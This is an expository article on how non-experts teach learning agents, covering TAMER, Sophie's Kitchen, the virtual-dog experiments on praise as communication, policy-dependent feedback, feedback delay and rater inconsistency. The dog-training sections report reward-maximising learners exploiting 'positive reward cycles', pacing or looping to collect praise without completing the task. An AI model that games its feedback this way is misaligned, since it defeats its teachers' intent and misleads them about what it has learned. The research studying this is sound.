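# Machine learning from non-expert human teachers: how people teach, and why tests with simulated teachers can mislead

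## How people teach machines interactively

In interactive machine learning, a person trains a system by repeatedly giving it input and seeing how it responds. The person may praise or criticise what the system does, correct it, compare two of its attempts, label examples, or carry out the task for it to copy.

In the traditional workflow, specialists gather data, train a model, inspect the results and begin again, and the people who know the subject can give feedback only between rounds. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes a project in which machine-learning specialists sorted protein structures into groups for a team of biochemists. The biochemists would object that two proteins did not belong together, or that a group was too small. The specialists then adjusted their settings, recomputed the groups and came back at the next meeting. An interactive system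 instead updates the model right after each input and changes only one aspect of it, and only a little, so even someone with no training in machine learning can steer it by trial and error. In the MIT course *Interactive Machine Learning*, Knox adds to the definition that the person must give the input on purpose, as a teacher.

### One round of teaching

A grid world is a board of square cells on which a program, the agent, moves one cell at a time. It is a classic testbed because experiments on it run fast and, as *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) points out, participants need no specialist knowledge. Suppose the agent has to reach a door while a person watches and can press one of two buttons, "good" or "bad".

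The agent stands in the cell just left of the door and moves down. The person sees that this leads away from the door and presses "bad". Now the algorithm has to make something of the press. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, set out a simple way to do it in a framework called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). The agent keeps a prediction, $\hat{H}(s,a)$, of the feedback the person would give for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Each press $h$, worth +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", moves the prediction part of the way towards what the person actually did:

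$$\hat{H}(s,a) \leftarrow \hat{H}(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,h - \hat{H}(s,a)\,]$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the prediction moves. If every prediction starts at 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, one "bad" lowers the prediction for "down" in that cell to −0.5. The agent always takes the action with the highest prediction, so the next time it is in that cell it tries something other than "down". Eventually it moves right, through the door. The person presses "good", the prediction for "right" rises to 0.5, and from then on the agent goes right. The algorithm leaves the predictions unchanged if the person presses nothing, since the person may have looked away or left satisfied.

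The round ends when the person sees the new behaviour and decides what to do next. This makes the person part of the system being studied. Amershi and colleagues report that students using Wekinator, a music program that learns to turn a performer's gestures into sounds, learned to give it cleaner examples, and some changed their goals to fit what it could already do. Teachers can only react to a change they can see, and *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) points out that researchers have paid less attention to whether users can tell that their feedback improved anything.

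### Terms from reinforcement learning

Much of the work on teaching agents uses terms from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical scores. The *state* $s$ is the situation the agent is in, which in the grid world is its cell. An *action* $a$ is something the agent can do in that state. A *policy* $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A *reward* $R(s,a)$ is the number the agent receives for taking action $a$ in state $s$. A designer usually writes the reward into the environment, for example −1 for every step that doesn't reach the door and +1 for the step that does.

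An agent that cared only about the next reward would never accept a cost now for a gain later. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms therefore maximise the *return*, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the next reward counts, and at 1 a distant reward counts as much as an immediate one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent two steps from the door that walks straight there collects −1 + 0.9 = −0.1. If it first takes a step away, it needs four steps in all and collects about −1.98. These two numbers are *action values*. The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$.

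An algorithm can treat a person's button presses as rewards and add them up over time, as it would with rewards set by a designer. Knox and Stone's agent instead seeks only the next press, because they assumed that an attentive person has already considered a move's long-term effects before judging it. Experiments are needed to test whether people judge moves this way.

### Kinds of teaching signal

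Buttons are only one way to teach. The table shows how a person might use each of the common signals in the grid world.

| Signal | What the person does | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback | Presses "good" or "bad" after a move | Watching, and judging what just happened |
| Preference comparison | Sees two routes and picks the better one | Watching both and weighing one against the other |
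| Label | Marks cells as "wall" or "floor" | Knowing the right category for each example |
| Demonstration | Steers the agent to the door with the arrow keys | Doing the task, through whatever controls there are |
| Correction | Takes over when the agent heads for a wall | Constant watching, quick reactions, and a better move in mind |
| Verbal instruction | Types "go round the wall on the left" | Putting the right behaviour into words |

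The main argument for simple praise and criticism is that they demand little of the teacher. Knox and Stone (2008) argued in *TAMER* that judging how well a task is done takes less expertise than doing it. A person who could not fly a simulated helicopter can still see that the agent is flying it badly. Advice is harder to give because people often know that something went wrong without knowing why. At the time, many systems also required the teacher to write advice in a scripting or programming language. Language models have largely removed that obstacle, but people still have to work out what advice to give.

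Knox and Stone's argument was an intuition when they made it, and it does not apply to every task. Almost anyone can judge a Tetris move or a tidy shelf, but not code. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish tasks that much of the population can judge from those that need a specialist even to evaluate, and they put coding in the second group. For specialist tasks they recommend richer signals, such as instructions and descriptions, because the specialist's time is scarce and a bare "good" leaves out most of what the specialist knows.

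Measurements of effort partly support the intuition. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compared two groups of twelve people who taught a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. One group answered preference questions about simulated motions. The other, from an earlier study, guided the arm by hand. Both groups were also given an explanation of what the robot was unsure about. On a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand averaged 3.8 for the questions and 31.7 for hand-guiding. Overall workload averaged 17.4 and 24.2, a difference that could be due to chance in groups this small. Without physical demand, the averages were 20.1 and 22.7. Answering questions clearly took less physical effort than hand-guiding, but the study offers little evidence that it took less mental effort.

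For some teachers, physical effort determines how they can teach. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, had participants watch videos of a robot and compared three ways of collecting their feedback: questionnaires, pairwise comparisons, and free comments in speech or text. The comments ranged from 4 to 226 words. Even small judgements can be tiring when repeated, and the study set a 30-minute limit to prevent extreme fatigue.

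Signals also differ in what they let a person express. In *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, Cui, Koppol and colleagues show this for a robot that restocks shelves by counting the questions the robot can ask and the answers the teacher can give. A request for a demonstration is a single question with endless possible answers. When the robot asks for a comparison instead, it can form 45 pairs from ten feasible motions, but the teacher can only pick one motion from each pair. If the robot offers two equally bad grasps, the teacher has no way to show it a good one. A teacher who can correct the robot has more freedom but also more work, because they must decide at every moment whether to step in and, if so, what the robot should do instead.

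It also matters whether the system asks for feedback or the person volunteers it. Metz and colleagues note that answering a question is quicker and easier than volunteering feedback, which requires staying alert for the right moment. People tend to volunteer feedback only when they feel strongly, so an unprompted thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer carries different information from a requested one. The meaning of silence also depends on who starts the exchange, and it may indicate agreement if the person was free to object.

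Demonstrations and corrections require more from the teacher, and algorithms tend to assume that the teacher gives good ones. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formally defines a demonstration as a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, that is generally assumed to be the best possible by the teacher's own standard. A correction changes an existing trajectory $\xi$ by some amount $\Delta\xi$, so that $\xi + \Delta\xi \succ \xi$, where $\succ$ means "is better than". *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) describes how a teacher corrects a robot arm, by watching it attempt the task and then physically changing its motion. A clumsy push can make the motion worse, but an algorithm that uses this definition of a correction will still learn from it as an improvement.

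Ratings and comparisons are the most common kinds of feedback in recent work on robots. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 experiments with real participants. Seven collected comparisons and seven collected ratings; two of these collected both. Four used corrections, three mixed several formats, and one used demonstrations. The review searched for work on feedback, so it would have missed most research on imitation.

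### Three meanings of "non-expert"

Researchers often say their systems are for non-experts, usually meaning people without training in machine learning. The term can also mean people who have little skill at the task or have never used the particular robot or interface. A teacher may be inexperienced in one of these ways and very experienced in the others.

In a study of Wekinator, a professional cellist trained the program to recognise her bowing gestures, taking part as a user of machine learning rather than a specialist in it. The program's mistakes showed her that her articulation was less precise than she had believed. Her examples were noisier than she thought, even though she was far more skilled at the task than most people who write learning algorithms.

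In *Interactive machine learning*, Ware, Frank and colleagues (2000) let people build classifiers (rules that sort examples into categories) by hand, using a two-dimensional display of the data. Even users who did not know the subject often built good classifiers. They succeeded when a few attributes were enough to make the prediction, but standard algorithms had the advantage when many attributes interacted.

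Teachers may also know a task well but be unfamiliar with the equipment. Nearly everyone has carried a cup of coffee across a table, but very few have done it by pushing a robot's arm. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the earlier study by Merker, Walker and Bobu, participants practised guiding the arm before they taught it. The experimenters also told them the four goals, which were to keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from electronics and from people. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) compared hand-guiding, a joystick and gestures, and asked participants to rate the difficulty of each task separately from the ease and precision of each method. Without separate ratings, researchers could not tell whether a poor demonstration came from a hard task or an awkward joystick.

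The three gaps probably call for different remedies. A little practice may be enough for people to learn an unfamiliar interface. For people without a computing background, Knox and Stone prepared instructions to be read aloud, then allowed about ten minutes of practice before about fifteen minutes of teaching. That is too little practice for someone to learn to play the cello or fly a helicopter well.

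### Where the field came from

Amershi and colleagues credit Fails and Olsen's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003) with bringing the term into human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, though Ware and colleagues had used it in a title in 2000. Fails and Olsen described a cycle of training, viewing and correcting, and built it into a tool called Crayons. To teach Crayons to find a hand in a picture, the user painted over a little of the skin and a little of the background. The first classifier labelled too much of the hand as background, so the user painted more skin where it had failed. The next version mislabelled some of the background as skin, and a few more strokes fixed that.

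Fast training made this possible. According to passages from the 2003 paper that Knox reproduces, classical methods assumed a few carefully chosen features, limited data, and training that could run for days. But Crayons computed more than 150 features for each pixel, typically learned from around 100,000 painted examples, and had to respond while the user was still looking at the screen. In a talk also titled *Interactive Machine Learning*, Olsen said a full round of annotating, training and seeing the result took four to five seconds.

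Researchers working on agents that act over time reached the same idea in a different way. One of the first such agents was Cobot, a program in the online community LambdaMOO that learned from many users' rewards and punishments. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006) specified that the intended teachers were "ordinary people (not experts in robotics or machine learning)". Earlier systems had simply let a person control the reward signal. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal) tested whether the feedback people give is compatible with the feedback such algorithms are designed to use. TAMER was later designed to let anyone who knows the task teach an agent.

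These systems are meant to learn from people, but researchers often test them with a simulated teacher, a program that gives feedback in a person's place. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, proposes a way to combine feedback from several non-expert trainers who vary in reliability, and evaluates it on simulated feedback. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of preference-based methods from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had validated fewer than half of the proposed algorithms with people other than themselves.

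## What people mean by reward and punishment

Treating a person's praise as a reward to maximise works if people give praise the way a designer writes a reward function. That means giving a fixed amount for each event, with the highest total for doing the task well. Three sets of experiments tested whether people give praise this way, using a simulated kitchen, a dog on a garden path and a dog with a record of past performance.

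### Teaching a simulated robot to bake

Thomaz and colleagues built a video game called Sophie's Kitchen. Sophie, a simulated robot, stands between a shelf, a table and an oven and has to bake a cake using flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. The robot can turn left or right, pick an object up, put it down, or use one object on another. It must put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them, move the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, give a reward of −1 and send Sophie back to the beginning. The kitchen has about 10,000 possible states.

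Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action by trial and error. Eighteen people gave rewards between −1 and +1 by dragging the mouse up for a green, positive message or down for a red, negative one. They could also click on an object to make the message about that object. The algorithm ignored this choice and applied every message to the situation as a whole. Thomaz and colleagues included the option only to find out what people were trying to communicate. The researchers told participants that they could give Sophie feedback but could not tell her what to do.

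Many participants still tried to use rewards to tell Sophie what to do next. When Sophie faced the shelf and the bowl or tray stood there empty, praise for that object could not be about anything Sophie had done, so it had to mean "use this next". Fifteen of the 18 participants gave rewards of this kind. For eight participants, fewer than half of the object-specific messages were about the object Sophie had last used. Q-learning cannot represent such a hint, because it credits each reward to the action just taken. If Sophie has just put the spoon down in the wrong place and the person praises the tray, Sophie becomes more likely to put the spoon in that wrong place again.

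People also praised more than they criticised. On average, 69.8% of a participant's rewards were positive. Most participants already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so its improvement cannot fully explain the imbalance. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have treated Sophie as a pupil in need of encouragement, and several participants said they believed it would learn better from positive feedback. Alternatively, people may have given up on criticism because it seemed to have no effect. A Q-learning agent that receives a negative reward lowers an estimate and carries on, which can look as if it ignored the feedback.

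If people praise a robot to encourage it, they might praise a cute robot even more. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) propose this hypothesis in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* and warn that a positive bias in feedback can keep a robot from reaching the best behaviour.

Thomaz addressed the other explanation by giving criticism a visible effect. Of the 97 people who played an online version of the game, some taught the original Sophie and others taught a version with an "undo" response. A reward below −0.25 made this second version reverse its last action if it could, for example by putting down what it had just picked up. The reward also lowered the action's value, as before. With the undo response, the average number of failed attempts fell from 6.94 to 4.37, and the number of actions before the first success fell from about 209 to 165. The total number of actions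 fell from about 256 to 224, a difference that could be due to chance. The undo response helped Sophie learn, but these results do not explain the positive bias, because an agent that reverses its mistakes would fail less often even if its teachers gave the same feedback.

The undo response also depends on how the agent interprets criticism. Praise means the last action was good, but "bad" can mean both that the last action was wrong and that the agent should now put things right. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, explored this double meaning both in the game and on a physical robot, Leonardo. When a teacher said "no" after an unsuccessful attempt, Leonardo waited for the teacher to lead it through the rest of the task instead of reversing its action. It then learned from the completed version.

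Another follow-up gave people a proper way to guide Sophie, by right-clicking on an object to direct its attention there. Thomaz and colleagues report that this significantly improved learning on several measures. People timed their guidance better when Sophie, before acting, looked at the objects it might use, giving more guidance when it had many options and less when it had few.

The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to give less feedback as the novelty wore off. Many participants ended up giving about one reward for every action. In interviews, people said they gave more feedback once they realised that it was helping even when Sophie did not react at once. They also stopped clicking on particular objects once they saw that it made no difference. These teachers kept revising their methods as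 they worked out how Sophie learned, whereas a designed reward function stays the same throughout training.

All but one of the participants taught Sophie the task, so Q-learning can work despite a good deal of misused reward. The sample was small, and a software error cut four sessions short, which left only 13 people for some of the analyses. The participants were also not all novices. They rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, with wide variation.

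### Reward as an incentive or as a comment

Guidance and encouragement are extra messages that people added to the reward signal. Ordinary praise for a correct action is ambiguous too. A parent who gives a child a sticker for using the toilet may expect the child to do it again to get another sticker, or to understand that using the toilet was the right thing to do. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues turned these expectations into two models of a learner and designed a task in which the models lead to different behaviour.

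A *reward-maximising* learner treats feedback as something to collect. If it takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives feedback $f$ and arrives in state $s'$, the value of that action is

$$Q(s,a) = f + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

It chooses whichever action has the highest value.

An *action-feedback* learner treats praise as evidence that an action was correct and punishment as evidence that it was wrong. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, which extended the work in 2019, wrote this as an inference about the policy $\pi^*$ that the teacher has in mind:

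$$P(\pi^* \mid h) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here $h$ is everything that has happened in training so far. The learner starts with some belief about which policies are likely, and then favours those that would best explain the feedback. Suppose it has two possible moves on a tile, gives each a 50% chance of being correct, and expects praise 90% of the time for a correct move and 10% for a wrong one. Praising a move once raises the learner's confidence in it to 90%, and praising it again raises that to about 99%. Further praise would barely change its confidence, so it has no reason to return to the tile for more.

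The task used a three-by-three grid. A virtual dog starts in the bottom-left tile and should follow a path up the left side and along the top to a house in the top-right corner. The other four tiles are a garden, which the dog should avoid. Imagine an owner who praises every correct step with +0.5 and scolds every wrong one with −0.5, while the dog walks in a loop:

| Step | Feedback | Running total |
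|---|---|---|
| Up the path | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Up the path | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| Right, along the path | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Down, into the garden | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Down, through the garden | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left, back onto the path | +0.5 | 1.0 |

The dog is back where it started, with four praises, two scoldings and a net reward of 1. This is a *positive reward cycle*, a loop of behaviour that collects net praise without completing the task. Going straight to the house earns four praises, or 2 in total, and ends the day's training. Three laps earn 3, and the dog can then start a fourth. Discounting does not necessarily remove the problem. With $\gamma = 0.9$, circling for ever is worth about 2.04 and going straight home about 1.72. The two kinds of learner behave alike only if $\gamma$ is at or near 0.

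An action-feedback learner would learn correctly from the same owner, because the comment on each step was accurate. An owner who expected the dog to maximise reward would have to teach differently, either by holding back praise until the dog reached the house or by punishing it more severely for being in the garden. Two punishments of −1 would exactly cancel the four praises. Ho and colleagues could therefore look for positive reward cycles in people's feedback to find out which kind of learner those people had in mind.

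### Training the dog

In the 2015 study, 39 people recruited online judged 24 single steps, which covered every possible move on the grid. Each step featured a different dog so that participants would judge each step in isolation. They answered on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock through scolding, doing nothing and praise to "a few delicious treats". Ho and colleagues chose dogs because they are familiar and because people are unlikely to credit them with sophisticated reasoning. A dog is therefore a good candidate for a learner that people would treat as a simple collector of rewards, if they treat any learner that way.

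For 36 of the 39 people, feedback on the loop's six steps added up to more than zero. The average was +1.20, slightly more than in the worked example. To check whether participants believed that a scolding hurts a dog more than praise pleases it, which would make the loop unattractive, Ho and colleagues asked whether a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback at all. Thirty-five of the 39 said it would. So people gave feedback that, by their own account of what dogs like, would reward the dog for going in circles.

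People used rewards and punishments as comments even when these were physical, like biscuits and shocks. A slider that mixes physical incentives with scolding and praise might confuse people, so Ho and colleagues repeated the task in 2019 with separate scales. Of 80 people, half used a physical scale, with a shock, a tap, a rub and a biscuit, and half used a verbal one. On the physical scale, 36 of 40 people produced at least one positive reward cycle, as did 35 of 40 on the verbal scale.

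The action-feedback model did not describe everyone. When Ho and colleagues grouped the original 39 participants by their pattern of feedback, one large group praised correct steps and punished wrong ones, as the model predicts. A second group of similar size praised the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was walking away from the house, which the researchers call *state training*. (Each group had 17 people in the 2015 analysis. A slightly different method in 2019 put 15 in the first and 16 in the second.) Neither model predicts state training. It also creates an even easier cycle, because a reward-maximising dog can pace back and forth on the path and earn praise at every step.

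Some state trainers may have misunderstood the goal, but only five failed to mention the house when asked beforehand what the dog should learn. Ho and colleagues suggest that state trainers may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it to go to the house. They may also have assumed that the dog could recognize path and garden as general categories, whereas both models learn about each tile separately. In either case, these teachers were telling the dog about places rather than individual moves.

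Another 37 people trained one dog over eight game days, which is more like teaching than judging single steps by 24 different dogs. The dog followed a script in which it improved over the first five days, behaved perfectly on the sixth and seventh, and walked the loop on the eighth. Participants believed they were having an effect, and rated the dog's responsiveness at 3.45 out of 5 on average. On the last day, 24 of the 37 gave the loop a positive total, with an average of +0.67. Both figures were lower than for isolated steps, because people had begun to praise correct steps less as the dog mastered them.

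This decline is the best evidence on the other side, since an owner who withdraws praise for the intermediate steps also removes the cycle. Ho and colleagues therefore gave 41 more people a longer course, in which the dog performed perfectly for seven days in a row before it walked the loop. The average total for the loop was +0.19, which was not distinguishable from zero. Praise for correct steps along the path had fallen but remained clearly positive, at about 0.43. Teachers do gradually withdraw praise from a successful learner, but so slowly that a reward-maximising learner would have found the loop long before they finished.

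Ho and colleagues tested whether teachers would notice and stop a learner that exploited their praise, which experiments with scripted dogs cannot show. They ran three experiments with 180 people each, using learners that learned from the feedback. Four of the six algorithms maximised reward, and two treated feedback as a comment from which to infer the teacher's intended policy. People taught all six to stay on the path, but could reliably teach the whole task only to the two that inferred the policy. The reward maximisers tended to walk up and down collecting praise without going into the house.

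Their teachers did not adapt. They praised the intermediate steps as much as the other learners' teachers did, and in one experiment they praised the most capable reward maximisers more than the less capable ones. The result was the same when participants had to teach a learner presented as a four-year-old boy called Alex to walk to the bathroom on the wooden floor and not on the white carpet. A reward maximiser could learn the original task from a strategy that people did not use. In simulations, all six algorithms learned the task from a fixed strategy that rewarded only reaching the house and punished walking backwards or into the garden.

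In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that it also makes sense for learners to treat praise as a comment. In one example, a mentor praises a student, Allen, for writing in short, clear sentences, but stops reading his work after he graduates. Allen should now stop writing clearly if he did it only to earn praise, but he can carry on if he took the praise as information about good writing. Teachers usually want a lesson to last after the teaching ends, and incentives alone do not achieve that.

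People seem to think about punishment in a similar way. Sarin, Ho and colleagues, in *Punishment*, found that people expect a punishment that conveys a message but leaves the recipient no worse off to work as well as one that imposes a loss. Mott and Solomon (2025) compared punishments aimed at the person with punishments aimed at the action. When recipients mistook one kind for the other, observers predicted their future behaviour from the kind they believed they had received, not the kind they had actually received. Both studies concern expectations about punishing people, so they support the general idea but do not show how anyone would teach a machine.

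### The same step after different behaviour

Even if praise is a comment on an action, a teacher might still judge the same action in the same state as right or wrong consistently. TAMER relies on this consistency when it keeps a single prediction of the person's feedback for each action in each state. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested the assumption by showing people the same action after different histories.

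MacGlashan and colleagues asked crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The experimenters told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them but took a long way round, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. Participants then trained the dog for three rounds, giving feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, where 0 meant doing nothing. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the alright route, and the experimenters compared the feedback participants gave on its first step.

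| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback on the step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The step was identical in all three groups, but people tended to reward it when the dog had previously been bad and to punish it otherwise. The bad group differed significantly from each of the others, while the alright and good groups did not differ significantly from each other. Such feedback is *policy-dependent*, meaning a person's response to an action changes with how well the learner has been behaving.

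Researchers had suspected this before, because trainers in several studies gave less feedback as training went on. Feedback could decline because the learner has improved, as when a teacher stops praising a dog that has mastered its task, or because the teacher is tired. MacGlashan and colleagues' design separates these explanations. Everyone judged the step after two rounds of training, so there is no obvious reason for one group to be more tired than another. Fatigue should also make people respond less, leaving the slider closer to its resting position at 0. It would not explain rewarding a step after bad behaviour and punishing the same step after good behaviour.

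One natural interpretation is that people reward improvement. MacGlashan and colleagues built the COACH algorithm on this idea, treating feedback as a measure of how much better an action is than the agent's current behaviour. The results fit this interpretation only in part. It predicts feedback close to zero for an alright dog that takes the alright route again, because the dog has become neither better nor worse. Instead, that dog received the harshest average of the three. Perhaps these participants had lost patience with a dog that was not improving, or perhaps they compared it with the good dog they had seen in the examples. The experiment shows that the learner's history affects feedback, but not how people take that history into account.

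The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the bad group the mean was well below the median, which suggests that some people punished the step severely even though it was an improvement. MacGlashan and colleagues do not state how many people took part. They also told participants how good the dog was. A teacher who had to judge this by watching might respond less strongly, although participants in Ho and colleagues' eight-day experiment judged the dog's ability very accurately from its movements alone.

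### Simple tasks and scripted learners

These results are strong evidence against treating a person's praise as a fixed quantity for an agent to maximise. A person may give the same positive number to mean "use that next", "keep going", "that was correct" or "that was better than last time", and an algorithm that receives only the number cannot distinguish these meanings. The confusion also affects people who understand reinforcement learning, and Ho and colleagues note that positive reward cycles are a common mistake even among them.

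Feedback became more frequent over time in Sophie's Kitchen and weaker in the dog-training task, but these findings are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Sophie's teachers chose when to send a message, and they sent more once they realised that the messages worked. The dog trainers had to respond to every step before they could continue, so only the strength of their responses could change. A teacher could easily do both, commenting more often but less emphatically as the learner improves.

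Of 18 people, 17 succeeded with Sophie, which maximised reward, yet many failed with reward-maximising dogs. The dog experiments offer a likely reason. The algorithms that were worst at maximising reward were the easiest to teach, because they settled on the first rewarding behaviour they found and never discovered the loops. Sophie used simple Q-learning in a kitchen with thousands of states, so it may not have discovered them either. If so, a more capable learner could do worse with the same teacher.

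All of this evidence comes from small, artificial tasks. The dogs were on small grids where every step was plainly right or wrong, and the experimenters told participants what the learner should end up doing. This makes it easy to comment on each action, which is much harder when a task has many good solutions or the teacher has only a vague idea of the goal. The virtual dogs and children also had no wishes of their own, whereas a real dog may want to play in the flower bed. Ho and colleagues did not test how people teach a learner presented as a robot or an AI system, and they leave open whether real children and dogs take praise as a comment on their behavior or as a treat.

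Another limitation of scripted learners is that they don't respond to teaching. Teachers normally change their approach when they see it fail, but a scripted dog improves or relapses whatever they do. The script did let MacGlashan and colleagues show everyone the same behaviour and compare responses to a single step. The 2019 study addressed the limitation for positive reward cycles by using live learning algorithms, but the 2017 study did not do this for its comparison of bad, alright and good dogs. The two studies also shared two researchers, Ho and Littman, so an independent test of that comparison with a dog that really learns would be valuable.

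## Delay, inconsistency and differences between teachers

A teacher who judges every action correctly can still mislead a learner. The feedback may arrive after the learner has moved on to another action, the teacher's standards may change during the session, and another teacher may score the same behaviour differently. Some of this is noise that cancels out as more feedback is collected, but much of it is not.

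### Praise that arrives late

A game character might take five actions a second, while the person watching needs 0.8 seconds to see what happened, judge it and press a button.

| Time (seconds) | What the character does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Jumps over a gap | Sees the jump and likes it |
| 0.2 | Runs forward | |
| 0.4 | Runs forward | |
| 0.6 | Turns round | |
| 0.8 | Runs back towards the gap | Presses "good" |

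An algorithm that credits the press to the current action will teach the character to run back towards the gap. The same person could teach a slow grid-world agent without trouble, and *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) notes that the problem is worst for agents that act often. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) found that human feedback could make learning worse when the algorithm ignored the delay.

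One remedy is to pause the agent after every step until the person has had time to respond. According to Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, it is more common to assume a fixed delay and apply each press to earlier actions. TAMER instead spreads the credit for a press over several actions, as *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) explains. It starts with a probability density $f(x)$ for a delay of $x$ seconds. If the press comes at time $t$, an action that lasted from $t_1$ to $t_2$ receives the credit

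$$c = \int_{t-t_2}^{t-t_1} f(x)\,dx$$

If every delay between 0.2 and 1 second is equally likely, the algorithm splits the credit for the press at 0.8 seconds equally among four actions: the jump, the two runs forward, and whatever the character did just before jumping. Turning round and running back get no credit. If the character jumps in many circumstances, the neighbouring actions will vary and the jump will stand out as the one that keeps earning praise. If it always runs forward after a jump, the algorithm cannot determine which of the two the person liked.

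It is unclear how accurate the assumed delay has to be. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) warns that performance can suffer greatly if the assumed delay does not match the person's real delay, but the algorithm proposed in *DQN-TAMER* still worked with a mismatch. No single delay will suit everyone, because reaction time depends on how hard the situation is to judge and how well the person is concentrating.

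### Random error and systematic shift

Suppose a person thinks a move deserves 7 out of 10, but carelessness adds or subtracts 2 points at random, so each score is 5 or 9. More feedback solves this problem because the errors average out. The average of $n$ scores is typically off by about $2/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1 point after four scores and 0.2 after a hundred.

Now suppose the person is careful but becomes stricter halfway through, so that every later score is 2 points lower. The agent discovers the move worth 7 only in the second half, so that move's scores average 5. It makes a move worth 6 only in the first half, and those scores average 6. The algorithm will rank the worse move higher, and a thousand more scores collected in the same way would increase its confidence in that ranking.

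### Scoring the same clips twice

*From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) measured how much people's scores change when the learner's behaviour stays the same. Ninety crowdworkers watched 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a green button. Half judged each clip "good" or "bad", and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The second hundred clips were identical to the first. The researchers did not tell participants this, and three robotics experts who tried the task beforehand did not notice the repetition.

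The table shows how often people agreed with their own earlier judgement. The last column gives the agreement expected from someone who chose at random and used every option equally often.

| Feedback | What counts as agreement | Self-agreement | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Same button | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10 | Same number | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% |
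| 0 to 10 | Within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% |

People rarely gave exactly the same number again, but they usually came close. Yu and colleagues chose the task because it was easy to understand, but people still contradicted themselves on almost a quarter of the clips, even when they had only two buttons.

Some of this inconsistency was systematic. For 74 of the 90 people, the average score moved by more than 0.5 points on the numerical scale, or more than 0.05 with the buttons. Some averages would move that far by chance, but a stricter statistical test still found a change in 15 of the 45 people who used buttons and 27 of the 45 who used numbers. Forty-eight of the 74 became more generous and 26 became harsher, so an algorithm could not correct everyone with the same adjustment.

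People differed even more from one another. Among people who gave numerical scores, each person's pattern of scoring differed significantly from those of 84% of the others, on average. Among people who used buttons, the figure was 58%. For example, a 6 can be faint praise from one person but clear criticism from someone who never scores below 5.

Yu and colleagues designed a method called STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics) to interpret each person's scores. It splits a person's first 20 scores at their average into a positive and a negative group. If someone only gives scores from 6 to 10, a 6 would count as criticism. Each later score joins whichever group leaves the two further apart. STEADY then replaces the score with a plus or minus sign and a weight. A score at the extreme end of its group gets extra weight, while one between the two groups' averages gets less. When a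 score could plausibly belong to either group, STEADY also moves the lowest positive score into the negative group and the highest negative score into the positive one.

The researchers tested STEADY by training a separate TAMER agent on each person's feedback and running every agent ten times on the real robot. Scores could range from −50 to 14 per run. The numerical scale was useful only after STEADY rescaled it. Agents trained with STEADY scored 4.22 points higher on average than agents trained on "good" and "bad", and 5.12 points higher than agents trained on the raw numbers with 5 subtracted.

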